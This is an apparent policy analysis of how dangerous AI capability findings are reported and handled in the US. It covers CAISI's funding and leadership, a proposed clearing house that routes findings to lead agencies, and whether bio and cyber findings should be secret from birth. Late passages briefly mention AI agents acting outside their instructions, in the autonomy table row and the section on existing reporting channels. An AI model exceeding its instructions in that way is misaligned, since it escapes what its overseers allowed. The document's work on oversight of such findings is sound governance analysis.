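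OpenAI has explicitly asked for a main contact, proposing in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) to strengthen CAISI as the federal government's primary institution for the safety of advanced AI. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company argues that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access needed to test such AI.

OpenAI has an interest in this, because the same blueprint would replace differing state laws with one national regime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that the blueprint specifies federal preemption of state law in much more detail than the testing methods, danger thresholds and testing bodies the system would depend on. Most of those do not exist yet. If Congress adopted only the preemption, developers would have fewer rules to follow and the institute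 would be no better at testing.

### What an institute cannot see or order

A general institute has little access to classified information. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the June 2026 order, under which NSA judges models in classified tests, gives no public definition of a "covered frontier model". Unless NSA shares its standard, CAISSI's staff could test a model thoroughly and still be unable to tell the developer whether the order covers it.

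Nuclear findings are even harder to handle, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts who may receive the details. CAISI could hire people with clearances and build secure rooms, but it may struggle to keep cleared staff, because engineers can earn far more at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that the institute should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Someone who joins for two years and waits six months for a clearance would spend a quarter of the tour unable to read classified files.

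Both institutes also lack the power to act on what they find. For example, they cannot buy vaccines or order a power company to fix its network. AISI therefore works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses.

CAISI had much less influence over the government's most important decisions about models in 2026. According to Transformer, it played only a marginal part when the administration decided to put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. It apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but its results seem to have made little difference. The decision came out of a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders with access to the President. Transformer considers CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, but neither officials nor companies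 are legally required to listen to them.

The export controls also weaken the argument that an institute without regulatory powers is easy to confide in, because they formally came from the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI. Nothing public shows that CAISI's tests prompted the controls, and Transformer's account suggests they didn't. Even so, a company's lawyers would probably ask for a written promise that the people who test a model won't pass the results to anyone who can block its sale.

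### CAISSI's money and leadership

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) reported that CAISI has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer had put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, but it also counted a $10 million loan spread over two years, which raised CAISI's annual total to about $15 million. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year.

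As a rough calculation, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for about 33 people if each cost $300,000 a year, including pay, equipment and overheads. That is about eight people each for its three main fields (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry) and for AI agents, with nothing left for computing.

The leadership has changed often. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reported that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic was part of the reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman, who runs NIST, has since also been acting director.

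The White House has also been taking more control. In October it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, CAISSI had stopped publishing its test reports.

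Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an institute whose staff work near the people making decisions is harder to ignore, as CAISI was over Mythos, but also easier to pressure.

Developers may worry more about what the White House does with a finding. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in open conflict with the administration. A company in that position has reason to hesitate before giving its worst test results to people who report to the President's aides. A company on good terms with the White House today might also worry that the relationship will sour.

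Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, said the government is encouraging the largest companies to set up their own testing or hire outside evaluators, which leaves it unclear what government testers are for. The institute's supporters could answer that a hired evaluator depends on the company for both access and fees, but CAISI also depends on the company for access because its agreements are voluntary.

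### Whether more money would fix it

Supporters reply that these faults come from a lack of funding, and they have some evidence. AISI does the same kind of work with a much larger budget and more than three times as many staff, and it has found more. Kratsios told the House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In June the committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

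More money would pay for biologists, computing and secure rooms, but it would not have kept Burns in his job or given CAISI a say over Mythos. AISI has no power to compel anyone either, yet it appears to have more influence within its government than CAISI has in its own, probably because of whom its leaders know. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ. Such connections help a developer's finding reach someone who can act on it, but they can disappear when the institute's leaders leave.

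A law would protect CAISI better than personal connections do, because a President can't simply abolish an office that Congress has established. The law would not necessarily stop the White House from replacing the director or ignoring the results. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license the outside auditors who check AI models. Licensing auditors would give the centre some authority, but it would weaken the case for confiding in it, because a developer would be reporting its problems to the office that licenses its auditor.

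Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy. The Energy Department already has supercomputers, classified laboratories and NNSA's weapons experts, so the move would do more than a larger budget to solve the problem of secret information. It would also put CAISI's staff in a department that has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

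## The case for a clearing house that passes findings to specialist agencies

A clearing house would only sort findings and pass them on, so it would not need the laboratories of a general institute or the legal powers of a specialist agency. O'Brien and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 for American companies, law and agencies.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work among three roles. Finders discover that a model can do something dangerous. They may be a developer's own staff, hired testers such as METR, government evaluators, or academics who probe a model after its release. The clearing house, as coordinator, collects and sorts their reports. Defenders then reduce the danger. They include government agencies, the developer, cloud companies that can refuse to run a model, and firms that make DNA to order.

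The coordinator should tell only the people who need to know, to give defenders as much time as possible. An attacker has to know that a capability exists and get hold of a model that has it, so defenders can still prepare while attackers lack either one.

### One office to report to, many to respond

A single receiver would most help finders who have no government contacts. A standard guide to disclosing software flaws describes the finder as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" An academic who finds that a design tool can make viruses more dangerous may not know whom to tell, and one well-publicised address would solve that problem. The office could also write a single reporting form, and it would notice if three companies reported the same new ability within a month.

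The government already runs offices of this kind. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and makes them available to investigators. The National Response Center takes calls about oil and chemical spills and alerts the agencies that deal with them.

O'Brien and colleagues model the response to findings on the way the government protects critical infrastructure. The government divides infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each a lead agency, such as the Energy Department for energy, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) watches for risks that cross sectors. Under the proposal, each kind of dangerous capability would likewise have a lead agency, and the clearing house would handle any without one. Each lead agency would run a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts to check findings and prepare response plans.

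The comparison has limits. A power company stays in the energy sector, and the Energy Department knows who runs it. A new model might produce findings for four working groups in one week, so its developer would report to one office and then answer questions from all four groups. O'Brien and colleagues also base their proposal on the infrastructure system without examining its problems, which they leave for later research.

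Changes in government have since overtaken several of the assignments they suggested.

| Kind of finding | Proposed lead in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | DHS | CAISSI tests models for chemical risk |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | CAISSI tests models; companies have no agreed health office to call |
| Cyberattack | CISA | NSA judges which models are covered |
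| Nuclear and radiological weapons | NNSA | No public instruction to test models |
| Deception and persuasion | CISA | Two other proposed members, the FBI's foreign influence task force and a State Department centre on foreign propaganda, have closed |
| Autonomous behaviour by the model | A team in the clearing house | No clearing house; CAISSI and NSA accept voluntary reports on agents that misbehave |

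### How the office would sort reports

Reports would describe tests and safeguards but leave out training secrets. Some details, such as the names of individual testers, would stay with the clearing house or the lead agency. O'Brien and colleagues also want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports and a way to check that reports are complete.

The staff would sort findings with something like the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which Carnegie Mellon University developed and CISA uses for software flaws. Analysts consider questions such as whether an attacker could automate the attack and how badly it could hurt the public. Their answers lead to one of four instructions: Track, Track* (a closer watch), Attend or Act. O'Brien and colleagues prefer this to the better-known method of scoring flaws out of ten, because people cannot tell from a technical severity score what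 to do next.

A recent test called DualChem shows how this might work. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, and it consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The score doesn't measure uplift, so a careful analyst might choose Track and ask for a trial with novices. If the model helped them a great deal, the analyst would move the finding up to Attend or Act.

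Such labels work only if people agree on what they mean. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one person might call a capability "high" risk at ten expected deaths, and another only at a thousand. They would send reports of the most severe threats, with hundreds or thousands of possible deaths, to the President and the National Security Council.

Several of the experts interviewed worried about gradual change. If each new model is only slightly better than the last at planning a virus experiment, no single report may look urgent. An office that receives every report can compare them over two years, provided it keeps the old ones and the tests stay similar enough.

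### What it would cost

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Staff would cost $6 million ($400,000 each), computer systems $1.5 million, and outreach and training $500,000.

They expect most early reports to come from five to ten companies that test their models about once a quarter. If each company sent one report a quarter for each of the six kinds of finding, the total would be 120 to 240 a year. For the total to reach 1,000, whistleblowers and outside researchers would have to supply the rest. Ten people sorting 1,000 reports a year full-time could spend about two and a half person-days on each.

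That is not much money for the federal government, though it is close to CAISI's whole annual budget of $10 million. Recruitment may be harder. The Council on Foreign Relations says the scarcest resource for an American oversight body is people who can run scientifically valid tests of advanced models, and notes that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A clearing house would need fewer such people than a testing institute would, but its staff would still have to spot bad tests in both virology and hacking.

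### Two imagined cases

In the cyber scenario, a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. After CISA confirms the finding, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find and patch flaws in several infrastructure sectors. Policymakers also require AI developers to guard their models better against theft. A year later, a hostile country builds a model that is about as good at hacking and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect.

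Much of this happened with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 without a clearing house, but CISA, the lead agency in the scenario, had to wait for the model. A clearing house might not have fixed that, because its reports would contain test results, not the model. In the scenario, CISA can repeat the developer's test only because Congress has already paid to expand the government's ability to test models. A coordinator could at least have noticed that CISA didn't have the model and pressed Anthropic or the White House about it.

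In the biological scenario, a developer makes a tool that designs viruses, and with each version more of its designs work. Academic researchers test the new version before release, and after they add software and fine-tune it, it gives real help with pathogen design. Some of its designs would also pass DNA manufacturers' checks, because those checks look for sequences similar to known pathogens. Forecasts suggest that many more groups could build a similar tool within six to twelve months.

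The researchers report the finding to the developer, which passes it to the clearing house if the law requires it. If the developer stays silent, the researchers can go to the clearing house themselves. The lead agency then checks the result in a Defense Department laboratory and brings in disease specialists to work out which viruses the tool could produce.

Over the longer term, the developer restricts the tool to people at recognised institutions, and DNA companies learn to screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. The government might also require each design to carry a digitally signed certificate recording what the user asked for. The federal office that funds vaccines could use the tool to design better ones.

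Several of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the tool. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as open-source in their summary, and a user who downloaded it could remove the access rules and the certificate. DNA companies could refuse orders without a certificate, but their screening is voluntary. A head start of six to twelve months is short for developing a vaccine.

### Where to put the office

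O'Brien and colleagues say there is no obvious home for the coordinator. The coordinator needs technical expertise, the trust of companies and agencies, independence and very good security. They list four possible government homes and also consider a private one.

| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office | Received compulsory reports from AI companies under Biden; understands AI chips | Its controls can block a company's foreign sales |
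| The AI institute, now CAISSI | Knows how to test models; is not a regulator | Has no permanent director and limited access to secrets |
| CISA | Already shares cyber warnings across agencies and companies; DHS also deals with weapons and disasters | Has lost about a third of its staff |
| The Energy Department's office for critical and emerging technologies | Close to NNSA and the classified laboratories | Much smaller than the other candidates |
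| A private body, such as Carnegie Mellon's software security centre | Could start without a new law and hire more easily | Harder to trust with national security secrets |

In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo based on the longer proposal, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) chose the export-control bureau as coordinator because it already received reports, its staff understood AI hardware, and it knew the companies that supply computing power. They acknowledged that the bureau lacked the resources for the role and shared little with other agencies, and they asked Congress to give it money and a clear assignment.

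The bureau looks like a weaker choice now. Its experience of receiving reports came from Biden's reporting rule, which Trump ended, as Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned the next administration might. After the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, a company would also have reason to hesitate before reporting to the bureau that runs such controls.

CISA would have been a reasonable choice in 2024, because its parent department covers more of the threats on the list than any other candidate's. It has since lost staff and would need to rebuild first. Companies would probably accept CAISI most easily, but White House supervision has weakened its claim to independence. A clearing house there would also be hard to distinguish from a general AI institute that forwards findings.

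### Newer proposals and Gold Eagle

The White House's 2025 plan for an AI information-sharing centre under DHS resembles one that a bipartisan group of senators suggested in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues objected to the senators' version because such centres usually belong to the private sector. They also feared that a centre for every AI risk would receive too many reports to find the urgent ones quickly.

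In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which also published the memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues, proposed an "Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse" to accredit auditors and help assign them to audits. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press. Neither proposal would send a capability finding to an agency that could act on it.

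The closest thing to a working clearing house is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026 under Trump's June order. Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with industry volunteers. It handles software flaws, and can coordinate repairs but cannot order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

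According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, and each report that meets CISA's requirements opens a case in the agency's older system for handling flaws. CISA said it needed the extra capacity because AI was finding so many more flaws. The 2024 estimate of 100 to 1,000 capability reports may be too low for the same reason, since outside researchers can also use AI to find dangerous capabilities and write reports. With 10,000 reports a year, the same ten people would have about two hours for each.

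The government could add capability findings to Gold Eagle, but they need different handling from software flaws. An office can discard a second report of the same flaw because one patch fixes it. If it discarded a report that a second model can design the same virus, it would lose the most important information, which is that the danger has spread. Gold Eagle also has no evident expertise in biology, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) predicts that Treasury will concentrate first on financial institutions.

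### Delay and theft

Supporters of direct reporting object that a clearing house adds a step. O'Brien and colleagues want deadlines for developers, and cite existing cyber rules that give companies 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour. But they set no deadline for the coordinator to pass reports on, which is a serious omission because the purpose of reporting is to gain time.

One solution would be for the clearing house to send high-priority reports to the lead agency within a day and do its own sorting afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted testers an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. The agency would receive some reports that turned out to be minor, but it would not lose a week of preparation. O'Brien and colleagues would also let a company call an agency directly, so nobody would have to wait in an emergency.

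Theft is a harder problem, because a database describing the most dangerous abilities of every leading model would attract foreign intelligence services. Leaving out training methods would make it less useful to someone building a rival model, but it would still show which model was worth stealing and for what purpose.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest sending each report to a whole working group at once, perhaps through a mailing list or something more secure, which adds to the risk. The biological group on their tentative list has 12 members including HHS, and five more bodies may join any group, so a finding about a virus could go to as many as 17 government offices and advisory bodies, plus any companies and outside experts in the group. It would be safer to send the details to the lead agency and let it decide who else needs them.

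### A coordinator that cannot read Restricted Data

O'Brien and colleagues warn that testers risk prosecution if a model reveals nuclear secrets, but they do not explain how the clearing house would receive such a finding. Its staff are meant to check that each finding is in the right category, which normally means reading it, but they could not lawfully read Restricted Data without the necessary clearances.

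A two-part report would solve much of this. The finder would send the clearing house a short notice with the model's name, the date of the test and the word "nuclear", and deliver the prompts and answers only to NNSA. The clearing house could then list the nuclear finding alongside the model's cyber and biological ones and ask NNSA a week later whether anyone had examined it. The notice would still need protection, because a thief could use it to choose which model to steal.

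The arrangement would fail if the finder did not recognise a nuclear secret. Suppose a tester asks a model how metals behave under extreme pressure and reports the answer as a chemistry finding. An analyst without a clearance might then open a document containing Restricted Data. The clearing house would need a procedure for this, such as isolating the file and calling the Energy Department. Putting the clearing house in the Energy Department would make it easier to hire people with the right clearances, but a biologist might not expect to report a virus there.

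The office would also need cleared staff to receive the results of NSA's classified hacking tests.

### Reports that go to the wrong agency

A finding can fit more than one category. The chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover ricin, a poisonous protein from castor beans. A report that a model helps people produce such a toxin could therefore go to DHS, the proposed lead for chemical weapons, or to HHS, the proposed lead for biological ones. O'Brien and colleagues name both the Defense Department and HHS as leads in their biological scenario, but only HHS in their list of working groups.

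Lists also go out of date. By 2024 DHS had already merged most of the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and the Office of Health Affairs, both on these lists, into its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, so a report addressed to either might not have reached anyone.

A developer that reports a finding to the wrong agency may never find out. A clearing house would make such mistakes easier to notice and correct, because it could require each recipient to acknowledge the report and try another agency if none did. It would also mean that only one list of recipients needed updating when the government reorganised. But it couldn't help if staff cuts had left no agency competent to handle the report.

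### Which parts exist

By late 2026 the government had several parts of a clearing house. Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws. CAISSI and NSA can test models, and they accept voluntary reports on AI agents that act outside their instructions. The Super Intelligence Force was working on an incident reporting system. California's AI law protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

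No federal office had the job of receiving all kinds of capability findings and passing them on. The government also had not publicly named lead agencies for biological, chemical and autonomous capabilities, or published common categories for deciding how urgent a finding is.

The President could assign lead agencies by executive order, but compulsory reporting is harder to establish. O'Brien and colleagues thought courts might reject Biden's use of the Defense Production Act for permanent reporting, and they wanted Congress to pass a new law modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December.

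## Whether nuclear-style secrecy should cover biological and cyber findings

When a developer learns that its model can help design a pathogen or write an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in), no law makes that finding secret from the start. Zhang and Henderson describe ordinary secrets as "born in the open", because they stay open until an official classifies them. One federal criminal law does apply to private instructions for weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. But it punishes only people who intend the instructions to be used in a violent crime or know that the recipient intends this, so it would not stop a company from publishing an incautious warning.

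### What the government can use instead

An agency can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so its simplest way to keep a biological or cyber finding secret is to fund the test. NSDD-189, a 1985 directive from President Reagan, requires an agency that funds basic research at a university to decide before it awards the grant whether to classify the results. If it doesn't classify them, it should normally let the researchers publish. The directive was still federal policy in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*.

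Deciding in advance whether to classify research doesn't work when the result is a surprise. In 2000, Australian researchers working on rodent fertility altered a mousepox virus and found that it could infect vaccinated mice. An official reading a proposal on rodent fertility would have had no reason to classify it. Findings about AI capabilities can be just as unexpected. A developer might train a model to write better software and discover that it has also become better at breaking into computer systems.

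Agencies can also add contract clauses that let them review papers before publication. The Congressional Research Service describes a survey that found 20 universities had received 103 such clauses in six months. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused contracts that contained them. An AI company with billions in private funding could refuse even more easily.

Secrecy orders on inventions can bind people who never took government money. Mark and Scher mention a 1917 law that let the patent commissioner keep some private inventions secret. Under the current version, from 1951, the patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention if a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, the office can renew it, and the owner can claim compensation. In 1978 the office imposed an order on a cipher device by George Davida,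 a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but soon withdrew it after his university protested. These orders would rarely apply to a capability finding, because a finding such as "this model can attack a power company" is not an invention, and a developer can avoid an order by not applying for a patent.

Export controls also apply to private information. The Commerce Department controls goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses, and sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular items. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and required a licence even to give Anthropic's own foreign employees access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced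 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. A Harvard Law Review essay explains one weakness. Export rules apply when someone releases controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not any particular output. Commerce's own export bureau had said that potential access to technology is not a release. The essay adds that Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead.

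Even lawful export controls are a poor way to keep findings secret, because they generally exempt basic research and information that is already public. A biologist might therefore need a licence to email a result to one foreign colleague but be free to post it on a public website.

Conditions on funding have a similar gap. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main US biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept grants from the National Institutes of Health, so private companies that take no grants can ignore them. Outside its grants, the government mostly has to persuade people. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The advisers changed their minds a few months later, and both journals published.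 Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies in the Netherlands, first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government.

### The case for secrecy from the start

All of these tools require an official to know about the information and act before it spreads. Under a born-secret rule, the duty to keep quiet would exist before anyone in government had heard of the finding. This matters because nobody can undo publication. Zhang and Henderson point out that an open model with nuclear secrets in its weights stays in circulation once its developer releases it. The same is true of a recipe for a more contagious virus. Officials who wrongly hold back a harmless paper can release it later, but they cannot take back a dangerous one they wrongly allowed.

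The argument is strongest if the dangerous facts are few. Bloomfield and colleagues offer some evidence that they are, at least for AI models that specialise in biology. ESM3, a model of proteins, did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues think controlling new biological data may work better than controlling computers or code, because the data is expensive to make and takes expertise.

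They propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with more checks at each level.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or similar organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or evade tests | Verified identity |
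| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease or resist vaccines and drugs | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would mostly run their programs in secure computing environments where the data is kept, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules naming specific virus families, kinds of data and quantities. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as government grantees. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

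This is much milder than the Atomic Energy Act because it covers only newly created data, lets qualified scientists use what it restricts, and gives them a right of appeal. But like born secrecy, it would restrict some AI outputs as soon as a model produced them, since Level 1 includes protein structures that software predicts from a genetic sequence.

The proposal would miss many capability findings. Jassi Pannu, one of its authors, told Axios that the concern is not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot that coaches a novice through published laboratory methods uses level 0 knowledge. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, which would make controls on laboratory measurements less useful. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, favours tiered access but says it is unclear whether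 controlling data on human pathogens alone would be enough.

### Mark and Scher's model for AI research

Mark and Scher consider applying the Atomic Energy Act's approach to AI research. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. Under this approach, Congress would let an agency classify certain discoveries about building AI, including privately funded ones, until the government judged them safe to publish. They present this as an example of a legally workable policy and do not prioritize it over others.

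Their main argument for secrecy in AI is also the main difficulty with it. A physicist with a bomb design cannot easily get plutonium, but someone with a good training algorithm may be able to rent or buy the computers to run it. The information therefore matters more in AI, and more people could misuse it. They think AI research would be extremely hard to keep secret without a strong classification scheme, and hard even with one. They cite Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with access to Top Secret files, whose leaks about the war in Ukraine spread through chat rooms in 2023.

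A scheme like this would also have to keep up with the research. According to Mark and Scher, an ordinary federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more in a second review. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Models are improving fast enough that a list of secret techniques could be out of date by the time it took effect, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from some of these steps. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this problem by covering "all data" on its subjects, but that covers far too much.

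The proposal covers information about how to build stronger models, so it would not necessarily make a capability finding secret. If a developer discovered that a new training method made its model much better at hacking, the method might be classified while the test results stayed open. A rival might then learn that the improvement was possible, but not how to achieve it.

### Why biology and software are harder to keep secret

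A secret is easier to keep among a few people. Suppose that everyone who knows a fact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting it out in a given year. If 100 people know it, it has about a 90% chance of staying secret that year (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), but if 5,000 know it, the chance is less than 1%. Nuclear laboratories employ thousands of people with clearances, but the need-to-know rule keeps most of them from seeing most secrets. Virologists have no such system. Gerald Epstein, a security specialist, told Congress in 2007 that classified work was a much smaller part of American biodefence than many people suspected, and he wanted a "heavy presumption of openness" to continue in biology (Aftergood, 2007, *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research*).

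People can also rediscover a secret that never leaks. Two security teams often find the same flaw in a widely used program, and AI models will make that more common. An order that silenced the first team would not stop a criminal from finding the flaw a month later.

A born-secret law for biology would also be hard to write. If it covered "all data concerning" how viruses spread or resist drugs, a doctor's observation that a patient's flu was not responding to the usual medicine would be secret, and she would need permission to warn another hospital. A narrower law would list particular viruses and experiments, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, but it could miss an unexpected finding like the mousepox result.

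Medical warnings are useful because other doctors hear them. A National Academies report on the life sciences concluded that restricting the flow of information was unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse and would make it harder for society to protect itself, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *National Academy Views Biosecurity, Access to Information*. Scientists also need each other's methods to check results. The American Society for Microbiology said its journals would not print papers that lacked the details needed to repeat an experiment, although its editors did ask for changes to a 2003 paper on botulinum toxin.

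*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who praises the data-level proposal, suggests that the pandemic is a useful test of even the milder rules. When Chinese scientists posted the virus's genome in January 2020, vaccine developers started work within days. Under the proposal, a newly sequenced virus that infects people would be level 1 data, so scientists elsewhere would have needed managed access. The exception for outbreaks might not have helped, because China had reported only a few dozen cases and officials might not yet have called it a serious outbreak. The rules would need to let scientists share a new genome before its level is settled.

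Secrecy does similar harm in software. Thousands of organisations may run the same flawed program, and each has to install the fix, so coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret only for a limited time. Permanent secrecy would help only the attackers who already knew about the flaw.

Finally, it is unclear whether the courts would allow a born-secret rule for biological and cyber findings. Judge Warren's order against *The Progressive* would be a weak precedent. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect university research and perhaps to protect commercial research less. If so, the rule might be easier to defend for an AI company's research than for virology, much of which is done in universities.

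### Nuclear, biological and cyber findings compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone needs besides information | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a large engineering effort | Laboratory skill, ordinary equipment and often DNA made to order | A computer and a way to reach the target |
| Who already knows the field | Weapons scientists, mostly with clearances | Researchers in universities, hospitals and companies worldwide | Programmers, security firms, governments and criminals |
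| How fast defenders can use a warning | Slowly, but few people need it | Days or weeks for DNA screening, months or longer for a vaccine | Often within days, if someone can write a patch |
| How long secrecy helps | Decades | Until there is a good defence, which may never come | Until users have installed the patch |

Controls on nuclear materials back up nuclear secrecy, so a leaked weapon design is rarely enough for a disaster. Few countries have ever acquired the bomb, but because of these controls, that is weak evidence that secrecy alone would work in other fields. Cyber has almost no equivalent controls, and a leaked exploit can do damage the same day. This makes cyber secrets more urgent to protect for a short time, but it doesn't justify protecting them for decades, because an old exploit is of little use against a patched system.

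Biology is the hardest case. Materials are a weaker barrier than in nuclear work, since researchers in New York assembled a working poliovirus in 2002 from DNA ordered by mail. Skill is still a barrier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, had money and trained scientists. But when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. A capable AI tutor could weaken that barrier by helping a novice see why an experiment failed. Classifying a few key papers would not prevent this, because the tutor would not need to reveal any secret fact.

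Biological defence is also slow, so the information stays dangerous for longer than a software flaw does. This is the best reason to treat some biological findings more like nuclear ones. It applies to a small group of facts, such as the exact changes that would make a particular virus spread better, and not to a report that a model scored well on a virology exam. It would be reasonable to withhold these facts even from other scientists until a vaccine or treatment exists.

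Much of the already classified information about biological weapons concerns who is trying to make them. Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from government and AI companies could share this kind of intelligence, starting with biology. Companies would send the centre their findings on models, and it would give them versions of classified reports with the most sensitive parts removed. The government could then keep its own secrets without claiming control over research done by others.

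Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. If ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, they write, perhaps governments should concentrate on "downstream interventions". They do not list any, but obvious examples are guarding uranium, screening DNA orders and patching software. Their doubt is weakest for nuclear weapons, the case they discuss, because secrecy still slows down countries that might be able to get the materials. It is much stronger for cyber, where patching a flaw makes the secret useless. In biology, DNA companies could stop some attackers who already had the information, but their screening is voluntary.

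## What an agency does with a finding: use it, keep it secret or publish it

A developer that reports a finding loses control of it. The agency may warn defenders or publish the finding, but it may also classify the finding or use the capability in its own work. The developer often can't tell what the agency has done, so the choice of agency depends partly on how much people trust each one. NSA raises the most doubts because it both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and the two often run the same software.

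### When the defender is also an attacker

If NSA's analysts learn of a flaw in a common office router and tell the maker, American offices become safer, but NSA may lose a way into a foreign ministry that uses the same router. A capability finding can create a similar conflict. If a developer reports that its model is unusually good at attacking one make of industrial control system, CISA, the civilian cyber agency, would want to warn American utilities, while NSA might prefer a quieter response that leaves foreign operators of the same equipment unprepared.

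Hiding the finding from NSA would do little to prevent this, because the agency was already using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and could measure the model's hacking ability itself. The larger risk is that other agencies never hear of the finding, which a developer can reduce by telling CISA as well.

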